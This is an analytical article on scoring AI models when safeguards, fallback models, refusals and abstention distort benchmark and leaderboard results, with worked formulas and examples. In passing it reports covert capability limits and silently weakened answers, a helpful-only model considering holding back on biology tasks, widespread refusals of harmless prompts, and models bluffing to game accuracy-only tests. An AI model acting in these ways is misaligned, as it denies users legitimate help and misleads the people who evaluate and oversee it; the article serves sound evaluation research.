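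A small difference in scoring can still change which model ranks first. Counting fallback-assisted tasks as failures lowered Fable 5.1's score on the Vals Index, Vals AI's overall measure, from 67.87 to 66.85 percent. In November, Vals AI's *The Public Standard for Real-World AI Benchmarks* (2026) put Fable 5.2 first with 71.31 percent, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 70.85 and Gemini 4 Carbon with 70.45. If Vals AI used a fallback again and the stricter rule lowered Fable 5.2's score by one point, Fable 5.2 would drop to third, provided the other two scores didn't change.

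### What other evaluators did

Artificial Analysis (2026) chose the blended score for its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests. Fable 5 scored 64.9, about five points ahead of GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 answered about 8 percent of the tasks in Fable 5's place, mostly science questions.

A blended score can differ from the model's true capability by at most the share of questions that were blocked, in either direction. On Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many disciplines, Fable 5 scored 53 percent and fell back on 9 percent of questions, so its true score is between 44 and 62 percent. If Fable 5 would have done at least as well as Opus 4.8 on the blocked questions, which is likely since it is the stronger model, the range narrows to between 53 and 62 percent. In that case, its measured lead of more than seven points over Opus 4.8 is either accurate or too small.

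Evaluators also measure the blocked share in different units. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that fallback models produced about 4 percent of the output tokens (the pieces of text a model writes) for Fable 5.1, while the earlier 8 percent for Fable 5 was a share of tasks. One long task can use as many tokens as dozens of short ones, so the lower figure doesn't show that blocking halved.

The most useful treatment is in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a collection of more than 1,000 long professional tasks built with over 250 industry experts. Its evaluators ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which switches to Opus 4.8 automatically and records the switch in a separate log entry. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, they separated the tasks Fable 5 did alone from those in which Opus 4.8 took part.

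On the tasks that safeguards didn't affect, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent, GPT-5.5 passed 23.8 percent and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8 percent. On all tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.0 percent and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0 percent. Counting only the unaffected tasks removes about half of Fable 5's two-point deficit. GPT-5.5 still leads by a point, so on this evidence Fable 5 would have trailed even without the refusals.

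The published composite of 22.0 doesn't match the other reported figures. The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of tasks and that the diverted tasks had a pass rate of 17.6 percent. With those figures, the fallback formula gives 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6 = 21.0. A composite of 22.0 would need a diverted share of only about 15 percent, so the figures probably don't all cover the same set of tasks. The one-point discrepancy is as large as the gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 on the untouched tasks.

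Fable 5 returned from its suspension in July with a stricter cyber classifier, so evaluators could compare the same product before and after the change. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported that the June version scored 65.5 percent on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, with a margin of error of about six points. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reported a score of 54.8 percent for the returned version.

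Nearly all of the loss was in debugging from the records of running software, where the score fell from 69.7 to 50.3 percent. Scores on tasks that involved building and connecting systems fell only two points, and the score on a separate test of professional office work did not change. In June, Opus 4.8 had trailed Fable 5 by 26 points on the debugging tasks. We would expect a 19-point loss if the new classifier sent about three-quarters of the debugging tasks to Opus 4.8.

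BridgeBench, another coding benchmark, had a similar share of interceptions after the July return, at nine of 12 debugging tasks. But its operators scored those nine as zero, so Fable 5 could get at most 25 percent on debugging. Under Mercor's rule, a similar interception rate left Fable 5 at about 50 percent on debugging and still in first place overall.

### The ProgramBench story

*How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First*, from the AI news outlet Machine Heart, reports that Fable 5 topped the ProgramBench leaderboard despite refusing every task and scoring zero. ProgramBench tests whether a model can rebuild a program without its source code.

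There is good evidence for the refusals. A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100 percent on ProgramBench, and Anthropic left Fable 5 out of its June results for this reason. The claim of first place is not well supported, because neither that article nor Anthropic's system card reports it.

The two halves of the story also need different scoring rules. If every question is blocked (b = 1) and blocked questions score zero, Fable 5 scores 0 and can't lead unless every other system also scores 0. With fallback, its result is f, the score of Opus 4.8. A fully blocked Fable 5 could therefore top a leaderboard that allowed fallback, but only through Opus 4.8's answers. Machine Heart also attributed the refusals to Anthropic's limits on AI-development requests, whereas Anthropic attributed them to its cyber classifiers.

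### Why the answered questions are a biased sample

Dropping blocked questions, so that they count neither for nor against a model, works if the safeguards block a typical mix of questions. Otherwise, it can distort the score. Suppose a model can solve 90 percent of the easy half of a test and 50 percent of the hard half, or 70 percent overall. Its score on the remaining questions would be 90 percent if its safeguards blocked the hard half and 50 percent if they blocked the easy half.

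Real safeguards are selective. LatchBio, which runs biology benchmarks, collected 10,552 attempts by Fable 5.1 and found that the model almost always refused work on pathogens, such as how viruses escape immunity. It never refused tasks on zebrafish, mice and other laboratory species. It counted genetic differences between samples but often refused to interpret them for human patients. Since interpretation may well be harder than counting, the questions it answered could easily be the simpler ones.

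On one of LatchBio's drug-research tests, Fable 5.1 answered only seven of 100 tasks. The bounds on its score are therefore 93 points apart, and even a perfect score on the answered tasks would rest on only seven of them. LatchBio concluded that it could hardly compare the model with Opus 5 numerically, so it compared their reasoning on individual tasks and found some clear improvements. In one task, only Fable 5.1 noticed that a tool's default setting would count genetic variants smaller than the question asked about.

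Scoring only the answered questions also biases the sample toward short tasks, because longer tasks give a classifier more chances to interrupt. If each step has a 1 percent chance of triggering a classifier, a 10-step task has a 90 percent chance of finishing uninterrupted, and a 100-step task has a 37 percent chance. This bias arises even if a task's difficulty has no effect on the classifier. On LatchBio's tests outside biosecurity, most refusals came after the model had started work, typically after four commands. Fable 5.1 refused every long-horizon task in LatchBio's tests.

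Which questions get answered also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools. On a test of spatial biology data, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3 percent of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8 percent of the time in Claude Code. Outside the biosecurity tests, Opus 5 had more refusals in Claude Code than in Pi. Two careful laboratories could therefore publish answered-only scores for the same model based on quite different questions.

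The SRE Bench figures show how easy such a sample is to misread. Fable 5.1 solved 42 percent of the tasks it completed alone, and the fallback-assisted runs solved 16 percent. The fallback models may be weaker, or the diverted tasks may be harder. Running Opus 5 on the 67 tasks that Fable 5.1 completed would help separate these explanations. If Opus 5 also solved about 42 percent, the difference in tasks would explain most of the gap.

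### Fairer comparisons

The simplest remedy is to score every model only on the questions that no model's safeguards blocked. The untouched tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* come close to this, and GPT-5.5's result on them is a much better comparison for Fable 5 than its result on the full test. A cruder version drops whole benchmarks. LLM Stats, a site that collects model scores, does this when it compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, charting only the tests where no safeguard replaced Fable 5's answers.

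The set of questions that every model answers shrinks as more models are added. If three models each block a different 15 percent of a test, only 55 percent of it remains. The remaining questions may also be a poor measure of the subject in dispute, since a comparison without biology questions can't show which model is better at biology.

On long tasks, a filter that checks only the question decides before the model starts work, but one that monitors the work may intervene more often when the model is struggling and trying unusual approaches. The tasks it didn't interrupt would then include a larger share of the model's successes. Scoring only those tasks would overstate the model's ability relative to its rivals, even though they faced the same tasks.

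Item response theory, a method from educational testing, makes use of all the answers. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty d, and estimates both from the full table of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

so a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance. Blocked questions are left blank and not marked wrong. The method can still estimate the model's ability, because other models' answers show how hard the remaining questions were.

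Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions, gets 90 percent of those right, and is blocked on the other 40. Its rivals answer all 100 and get 90 percent right on the same 60 and 60 percent on the other 40. The method rates the model equal to its rivals and predicts that it would also get 60 percent on the blocked questions, for a total score of 78 percent. Counting only the answered questions would give it 90 percent.

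The prediction assumes that one number describes a model's ability in every subject. A model with unusually good biology would get no credit for it if all its biology questions were blocked. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses a related approach to combine whole benchmarks in its Capabilities Index. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Epoch AI couldn't finish testing Fable 5 before the suspension but still ranked it first, largely because of its strength in mathematics. Mowshowitz thought the published margins of error were far too broad, but broad margins seem right to me because the estimate depends so heavily on mathematics.

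Bounds can be compared without assuming anything about the blocked questions. If one model's lower bound is above another's upper bound, the first is ahead on that test, apart from sampling error. This rarely happens when a third or more of the questions are blocked, but the plausible assumption that the main model would do at least as well as its fallback on those questions can narrow the range a lot. The score with fallback then becomes the lower bound. For Fable 5 on GPQA, the range shrinks from 56–96 percent to 93–96 percent. On SRE Bench it shrinks only to 23–85 percent, because the fallback models solved so few of the diverted tasks.

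### Refusals that leave no record

All of these methods require the evaluator to know which questions were blocked. They would not have worked under Anthropic's original hidden limits on AI-development requests, because the evaluator would have recorded b as zero and calculated the same wrong number for the upper and lower bounds.

Anthropic estimated that its covert limits on Claude Fable 5 would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. If a general benchmark contained the same share of such requests, its score could fall by at most 0.03 points. But the limits targeted work such as building the systems that train large models, so they could have affected almost every task in a benchmark on that subject. Anthropic soon replaced the limits with a visible fallback, which evaluators can count. Other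 companies may still have hidden measures. Mowshowitz relays a remark by Kai Williams that Google silently weakens some answers to stop competitors from training models on them.

A model can also hold back without a safeguard causing it to, as the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 considered doing on a few biology tasks. This behavior would not appear in a log of blocked questions.

An evaluator can check whether safeguards or caution are lowering a model's score by giving the model the same task with a different stated purpose, much as RefusalBench keeps the task fixed and changes only the protein. If both versions are equally difficult, a lower score on one can't be due to lack of skill.

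The method is limited because the evaluator must guess what the model is reacting to. If the model holds back because of the programming language, varying the purpose will reveal nothing.

### Which score is the right one

Mowshowitz argues for scoring the product as it is sold, because "the benchmark is the benchmark". If a classifier routes a question to Opus 4.8, Opus 4.8's answer counts, since that is what a customer would get. This means Fable 5's score is not Mythos 5's score, which Mowshowitz thinks is right, although ideally Anthropic would publish both, along with the share of tasks that trigger a safeguard.

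*Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out a weakness of this approach. Anthropic can retune its classifiers at any time, so a score can go out of date. Mercor's results support this, since the score fell by more than ten points within weeks under the same name. But the article goes too far when it says that the safeguards have made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly. That is true only on some subjects. On others, the blocked share is small enough for useful bounds, and an evaluator can date each score and state the safeguard settings. Anthropic tests either Fable 5 or Mythos 5, depending on what it wants to know.

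A buyer needs the score a model gets with its safeguards on, from a test where they block about the same share of requests as in the buyer's own work. Programmers who call Fable 5.1 directly for tasks like those in SRE Bench should expect a score of about 11 percent with the fallback off and 23 percent with it on. The choice hardly matters for a law firm, because the two scores on Vals AI's legal research test were 54.3 and 55.3 percent. Refusals also cause problems that no benchmark measures. Mowshowitz quotes Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who reported that several heavy users there seriously tried OpenAI's coding tool after nonsensical refusals from Fable 5 and came to prefer it to Opus 4.8.

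The zero-scored result is nearly useless for assessing misuse risk because it leaves out what the model could do without its safeguards. Until there is direct evidence, such as a test of a helpful-only version, the prudent figure is the upper bound, even when it is as uninformative as 85 percent.

Someone predicting which company will build the strongest model next year should compare models on the tasks where none of them was blocked, because a developer can loosen a classifier in days but usually needs months to train a better model. On *Agents' Last Exam*, that means starting from GPT-5.5's one-point lead on those tasks rather than the two-point lead in the overall results. Someone predicting which model will top a particular public leaderboard should instead predict scores with safeguards on, and also has to guess how many questions the next classifier will block.

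## Refusals in leaderboards based on users' votes

Leaderboards based on users' votes have no answer key, so they have no rule for scoring a refusal. How much a refusal lowers a model's rating depends on how voters react to it. The best-known leaderboard of this kind is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena.

A user types a prompt on any subject, two anonymous models answer it, and the user picks the better answer or calls a tie. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the models' names appear only after the vote, and votes from users who already know the names don't count towards the ranking.

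### From votes to ratings

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives each AI model i a strength s_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

This is the same curve as in item response theory, with an opponent in place of a question. A computer then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. We can also write the formula as logit P(i beats j) = s_i − s_j, where the logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)).

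Leaderboards usually multiply the strengths by about 174 so that the ratings resemble chess ratings. On that scale, a model with a 42-point lead should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−42/400)), or 56 percent, of its votes against the lower-rated model. Mowshowitz gives these figures for Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work that also rates models by paired comparisons. A model can therefore trail visibly on such a board and still win 44 percent of its comparisons with the leader.

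### How people vote on refusals

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) measured how refusals affect votes, using 49,938 single-prompt Chatbot Arena comparisons. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a language model to label the rest, which was 88 percent accurate on a test set. The labels separate ethical refusals, where the model cites harm, law or decency, from technical refusals, where it lacks the information or ability. An answer that raises a concern but still attempts the task counts as a disclaimer.

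Ordinary answers won 36 percent of their comparisons, lost 33 percent and tied the rest. Technical refusals won 16 percent and ethical refusals 8 percent. Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won only 4 percent. After controlling for the models involved and the length of the answers, Pasch still found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21.

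Voters punished ethical disclaimers much less than refusals. Disclaimers won 27 percent of their comparisons with ordinary answers, so a cautious developer can avoid most of the penalty by having its model help with part of a request. Longer refusals also did better than short ones.

Many leaderboards use an AI judge instead of human voters. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B judge the same comparisons. Ethical refusals won 31 percent of the time with GPT-4o and 27 percent with Llama, nearly four times their win rate with human voters. But the AI judges also declared far fewer ties, which raises the win rate of every kind of answer. The table excludes ties and shows the percentage of the remaining comparisons that each kind of answer won.

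| Kind of answer | People | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 52 | 51 | 52 |
| Technical refusal | 26 | 31 | 27 |
| Ethical refusal | 14 | 38 | 32 |

The gap between people and AI judges shrinks but remains large for ethical refusals, and nearly disappears for technical ones. Pasch attributes this to developers training the judges to treat ethical refusals as good behaviour. Another possible reason is that the person who typed the prompt wanted the answer, which the AI judge doesn't need. Either way, a model that refuses often will tend to rank higher on a leaderboard that uses AI judges than on one that uses human voters.

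### Later evidence

Pasch's votes date from before 2025, and newer models phrase their refusals differently. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that GPT-4o gave no reason in 92 percent of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 cited ethics in 92 percent. The 8 percent win rate may be too high or too low for current models, because Pasch's voters preferred longer refusals but disliked moral reasons more than technical ones.

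Later studies with other methods mostly agree that refusals displease users. In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants reacted worst to direct refusals and most mildly to partial help. Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) were less satisfied with refusals than with hallucinations, which are false answers presented as true. An explanation raised their satisfaction with occasional refusals from 1.23 to 1.91, which was still low.

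Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, points out that Pasch's study makes no causal adjustment. Kireyev's own method uses the randomness in chatbots' answers, since the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Comparing these cases in public chat logs shows how much a refusal changes the chance that the user sends another message. Of 13 combinations of model and user group with enough data, seven showed a clear drop in that chance, from 3 percentage points for GPT-4o in one group to 17 for the original GPT-4. The other six showed no clear effect. Leaving a conversation isn't the same as voting against a model, but the variation suggests that a single penalty for refusals wouldn't fit every model and audience.

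*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) also uses Arena's votes to examine competition between companies. It finds that proprietary models give better answers than open-source ones but refuse more often, which lets weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. We would expect this pattern if caution hides part of a capability lead.

### Adding a term for refusals

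Arena already corrects its ratings for another influence on voters, the style of the answers. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group that started the leaderboard, describes the method, called style control, which adds terms to the Bradley-Terry model for the differences in length and formatting between the two answers. The fit then separates the effect of style on votes from the effect of the AI models' strength.

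Length had by far the largest effect, about eight times that of any formatting feature. With the full adjustment, xAI's Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS mentioned "common words associated with refusal" as another feature one could include, but left it out of this first version. A term for refusals would look like this:

logit P(i beats j) = s_i − s_j + g(R_i − R_j)

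R_i is 1 if model i refused the prompt and 0 if it didn't. g is the effect of a refusal on the vote, and it is negative if voters dislike refusals. The computer estimates g together with the strengths. The term is zero when both models refuse or neither does.

Suppose models A and B are equally strong, B never refuses, and A refuses 5 percent of prompts. Leaving out ties, A wins half the votes on the prompts it answers and, at the rate in Pasch's data, 13.6 percent of the votes on the prompts it refuses:

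0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 13.6 = 48.2 percent

An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit would rate A 13 points below B. Adding the refusal term gives a g of −1.85, which accounts for the votes A lost by refusing. The votes on the other 95 percent of prompts then give the two models equal ratings.

A loses roughly 2.5 points for each percent of prompts it refuses, and 51 points at 20 percent. At a refusal rate of 5 percent, the loss is 13 points, and it couldn't exceed 17 even if A lost every vote on the prompts it refuses. Counting each tie as half a win would reduce the 13 points to between 7 and 8, because 41 percent of the votes on ethical refusals were ties. With GPT-4o as the judge and ties left out, A would lose about 4 points.

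Style control probably already restores some of the points that models lose by refusing, since refusals tend to be short and it attributes part of their losses to length. But Pasch found a large penalty for refusals even after controlling for length, so style control can't fully correct for them.

### What the correction assumes

The corrected rating, like the answered-only score for a fixed benchmark, assumes that A would have done as well on the prompts it refused as on the ones it answered. It therefore overrates a model that refuses mostly in its weak subjects.

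Using one value of g for all models is also a simplification. A model that refuses politely and offers an alternative loses fewer votes than average, so the correction would give it back more points than it lost, while a model that refuses curtly would get back too few.

Some refusals are mistakes, and there is a good case for letting them affect a model's ranking. In Pasch's data, 70 percent of the ethical refusals were responses to prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool didn't flag, such as requests for lighthearted jokes or for ways to cheat in a video game. A model that treats a harmless request as harmful has misunderstood it, and understanding requests is part of a model's skill. These refusals also won less often, 7 percent of the time compared with 11 percent for refusals of flagged prompts.

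One could correct only for refusals of prompts that the moderation tool flagged. If A's refusals had the same mix as those in Pasch's data, A would regain about 3 of its 13 points. This correction may be too strict, because the tool misses some harmful requests and because a mistaken block by a separate classifier is not evidence about the model's own understanding.

A refusal can also hide a lack of ability. The correction should not apply to technical refusals, since a model that can't do a task should lose the vote. However, Pasch's labelling rule counted an answer as an ethical refusal if it gave both kinds of reason, so a model could get credit for tasks it couldn't do. Refusals with no stated reason are even harder to classify, and they made up 23 percent of the refusals in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. Only 1 percent cited a lack of ability, but a model's stated reason may not be the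 real one.

The size of the correction also depends on Arena's users, because they choose the prompts and the mix changes over time. In May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats, where prompts are more often long, difficult or about coding. Such a change could alter how much refusals lower a model's score even if its developer changed nothing.

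Finally, the corrected rating describes a product that nobody can use. A leaderboard could therefore publish both ratings, the corrected one for comparing underlying capability and the uncorrected one for people choosing a chatbot.

A refusal term cannot correct for safeguards that still give the user an answer, such as a fallback model or a hidden limit, because the response isn't counted as a refusal (R = 0).

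### How Arena treats refusals now

Arena has recorded all changes to its methods in its changelog since July 2025. As of late October 2026, the changelog lists no correction for refusals. A refusal on the text leaderboard is therefore scored like any other answer, and voters tend to dislike refusals.

Arena removes some requests that a model has no means of fulfilling. In September 2025 it began to filter out prompts that asked for pictures from models whose image output was off. In May 2026 it also added corrections to the Bradley-Terry fit, including one for a bias towards the answer on the left and another for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of a chat. In July it launched a leaderboard that takes factual accuracy into account as well as votes. Adding a term for refusals would be a modest technical change. Scale AI runs a competing leaderboard, and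 its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* lists length, formatting and loading time among the factors it adjusts for.

Outsiders would find it harder to correct for refusals themselves, because they would need the models' answers to know which one refused. Arena's ranking code is public, but its FAQ describes the available data as prompts, votes and model pairings, without full conversations.

Two other policies affect how many refusals voters see. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer may choose its model's standing instructions, which can greatly change how often the model refuses. After Fable 5 returned from its suspension, Arena restricted the model's scores on four leaderboards, including those for code and search, to votes from 1 July onwards, so those scores reflect the safeguards it had after its return.

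Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks agents by what happens while people use them for real work. Its launch article, *Agent Arena*, defines "confirmed success" by whether the user marks a task as a success or a failure, and another measure compares praise with complaints. An agent that declines a task will probably get a failure mark or a complaint, so refusals lower its score here too.

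Other measures treated caution less consistently. At launch, Arena scored agents on how quickly they recovered from a failed command, with an extra penalty for giving up. In October it switched to counting failures per command, which did not penalize an agent for declining to run a risky command. Arena revised the measures again in November.

Fable 5 took first place on Agent Arena in June, with record leads in confirmed success and in praise relative to complaints. It was weaker in steerability, which at the time measured whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. Arena commented, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that Fable 5 may be hard to steer if it "can't/doesn't want to do something", but the steerability score does not distinguish inability from unwillingness.

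## Answering or abstaining when unsure

A chatbot may also decline to answer even a harmless question because it is unsure, which researchers call abstention. A model that abstains behaves as if it had a confidence threshold, answering when it is confident enough of being right and otherwise saying that it doesn't know. Training can raise or lower this threshold, and a high threshold lowers the score on most benchmarks.

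Suppose model A reliably answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on the rest, with a 20 percent chance of being right each time. On average, it gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B reliably answers 55 correctly and abstains on the other 45. A test that counts only right answers ranks A first, 60 to 55, although B can reliably answer more questions. If the test also subtracts a point for each error, A scores 20 and B still scores 55.

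B would also win if the two models had the same policy. If both guessed with 20 percent success, B would get 64 right and A 60. If neither guessed, B would lead 55 to 50.

### How large the penalty should be

Suppose a right answer earns one point, an error costs w points, and an abstention scores zero. A model with a probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)w points from answering, which is more than zero only if p is above w / (1 + w). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the examiner should therefore set

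w = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50 percent requires a penalty of 1 point, 75 percent requires 3, and 90 percent requires 9.

If the models keep guessing or abstaining as they do now, A stays ahead of B only while the penalty for an error is below an eighth of a point. If the examiner announces the penalty and both models guess only when that raises their expected score, B leads whatever the penalty is. A guess with a 20 percent chance of success raises the expected score only when the penalty is below a quarter of a point. Both models therefore guess below that level, where B leads by 4 to 5 points, and abstain above it, where B leads by 5.

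### The case against accuracy-only tests

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of grading models rewards guessing. When a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model can expect a higher score from guessing than from abstaining, however unsure it is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for abstaining. They argue that developers who optimise for such tests produce models that bluff. When asked to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

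They propose stating a confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions of benchmarks already in use. They think extra hallucination tests would do little while the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

One reply is that users want answers. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in The Conversation in September 2025 that people would abandon a chatbot that said "I don't know" to 30 percent of their questions. A user study that found people less satisfied with refusals than with hallucinations supports his argument. User preference gives developers a reason to keep the confidence threshold for answering low even if the benchmarks change, but it doesn't make accuracy a better measure of what a model knows.

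Another objection is that some wrong answers are not guesses. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that models can repeat common human misconceptions, and that a grader may mark a valid answer wrong because the answer key omits it. No penalty for wrong answers will make a model abstain when it is sure of a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues themselves trace the errors to the first stage of training, where a model sees many facts only once, and use test scoring to explain why the errors persist.

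The right penalty also depends on the task. A wrong guess about a software fault does little harm if an automatic test catches it a minute later, while a wrong drug dose can kill someone. Kalai and colleagues accept that an ideal penalty would reflect such harms, but consider even an arbitrary threshold fair if the test states it. A stated threshold works well for comparing models because they all face the same known rule, but a leaderboard's organizers still have to decide which threshold to use for the headline ranking.

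### Separating skill from the threshold

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, treats the ability to tell two things apart and the willingness to act as separate traits. A radar operator who reports every flicker will catch more aircraft than a hesitant colleague and raise more false alarms, but may be no better at telling aircraft from noise.

For a language model, imagine that it drafts an answer to every question and attaches a level of confidence to each draft. Right drafts tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. If both follow bell curves of the same width, the distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is

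d′ = z(share of right drafts given) − z(share of wrong drafts given)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ ("d-prime") means the model better distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. The threshold for answering can move without changing d′.

In the table, both models would get 50 of 100 questions right if they had to answer all of them. The figures are rounded to whole questions.

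| Model and threshold | d′ | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, high threshold | 1 | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| C, low threshold | 1 | 47 | 35 | 12 |
| D, high threshold | 2 | 42 | 8 | 34 |

Lowering C's threshold for answering raises its accuracy from 35 to 47 percent, which puts it ahead of D, even though D is much better at recognising its own errors. A comparison of capability should credit a model for what it knows and for how well it recognises its errors (its d′), and treat the threshold as a choice.

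### Curves that cross

A risk-coverage curve shows the same trade-off without assuming bell curves. The evaluator sorts a model's answers from most to least confident and plots the error rate among the answers given (the risk) against the share of questions answered (the coverage). Changing the threshold moves the model along its curve. To get a lower curve, the model needs more knowledge or a better sense of when it is wrong.

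The next table gives the error rates of models A and B from the first example and of a new model, E. E is certain of only 40 answers but has a 50 percent chance on each of the other 60, perhaps because it can usually narrow each one down to two possibilities.

| Share of questions answered | A's error rate | B's error rate | E's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 60% | 13% | 7% | 17% |
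| 80% | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| 100% | 40% | 36% | 30% |

B does at least as well as A at every level of coverage, so B is the better model for any user. The curves of B and E cross at 80 percent coverage, so which of them is better overall depends on how bad an error is. If the examiner announces the penalty for an error, E scores higher when the penalty is below half a point (a confidence threshold of one third), and B scores higher when it is above that.

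Most leaderboards publish only one point on each model's curve. That is enough to rank two models if one gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones, because it scores higher whatever the penalty for wrong answers. If one gives more of both, the ranking depends on the penalty, and the two points don't show whether the curves cross.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis built a benchmark that charges for errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a set of 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, which models must answer without searching the web. The main score is

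index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

Partly right answers and abstentions add nothing to the index, which runs from −100 to 100. The grader counts a refusal on grounds of harm as an abstention, so refusing lowers a model's score less here than on most tests.

Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get fully right. Readers can multiply this rate by the share of questions not fully right to get the share answered wrongly, and then apply their own penalty. The table does this for four models from the November 2025 launch. The last four columns are scores per 100 questions.

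| Model | Right | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 39 | 19 | 0 | −78 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39 | 49 | 39 | 14 | −10 | −109 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36 | 31 | 36 | 20 | 5 | −58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 | 22 | 16 | 5 | −6 | −50 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 tie for the highest accuracy, while Opus 4.1 leads on the index, which uses a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 3, Haiku 4.5 comes first, although it answers far fewer questions correctly than the others.

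A model that abstained on every question would beat all four at a penalty of 3. Even on the published index, its score of zero would have placed it fourth of 36. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could halve the penalty, which would lower the break-even confidence from one half to one third.

The index's instructions also don't specify how much worse an error is than an abstention, which Kalai and colleagues consider essential information. They specify only that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, so a model that is 40 percent sure can't work out that abstaining would score better on average. The index therefore partly measures how close each model's usual threshold for answering is to 50 percent.

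### Recent models on the index

A comparison of two Google models shows the effect of abstaining most clearly. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the model's accuracy was 53 percent, comparable to Gemini 3 Pro's, but its hallucination rate was 50 percent, down from 88, and its index was 17 points higher. A benchmark that counts only right answers would have shown almost no change. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had only raised its threshold for answering, it would normally have given fewer right answers, so it probably also became better at recognising its errors, unless nearly all the guesses it gave up were wrong.

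Before Fable 5 was released, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, at 57 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro first on the index. Fable 5 took the lead on the index in June 2026 with 40 points, seven more than Gemini. Artificial Analysis attributed the lead mainly to higher accuracy. The Decoder put Fable 5's hallucination rate at launch at 55 percent, in the middle of the field.

Fable 5's index of 40 and hallucination rate of 55 percent imply about 61 right and 21 wrong answers per 100 questions. Gemini's February figures imply 53 right and 23 or 24 wrong. Fable 5 had a higher hallucination rate than Gemini but made slightly fewer errors, because it answered more questions correctly and had fewer left to get wrong. Opus 4.8 handled 9 percent of the questions in Fable 5's place, so the figures don't describe only Fable 5's knowledge and its threshold for answering.

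The hallucination rate of Opus 5 is easy to misread for the same reason. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reported that the model was 7 points more accurate than Opus 4.8, and that its hallucination rate had risen by 14 points to 50 percent because it answered more often when uncertain. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, including those it declines to answer. Suppose Opus 4.8 got 50 of 100 questions right. It would then have got 18 wrong, and Opus 5 would have got 57 right and between 21 and 22 wrong. Gaining seven right answers for three or four more errors is a good trade unless an error does at least about twice as much harm as a right answer does good. Even with no extra errors, the hallucination rate would have risen from 36 to 42 percent, because the same 18 errors would be divided by 43 questions instead of 50.

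Hallucination rates from different months may not be comparable. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 63.6 percent for Fable 5 in September, up from 55 percent at launch. A later Artificial Analysis leaderboard gave Opus 5 an accuracy of 61 percent and an index of 37, which implies a hallucination rate of about 60 percent. Both models' rates rose though neither model had a new version, so the test or its set-up probably changed.

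The September comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 avoids this problem. Fable 5.1 got 67.2 percent of the questions right, compared with 65.4 percent for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate was 72.6 percent. It gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so the two models tied on the index. Fable 5.1 leads if wrong answers carry no penalty, and trails by 3.6 points if each one loses three points.

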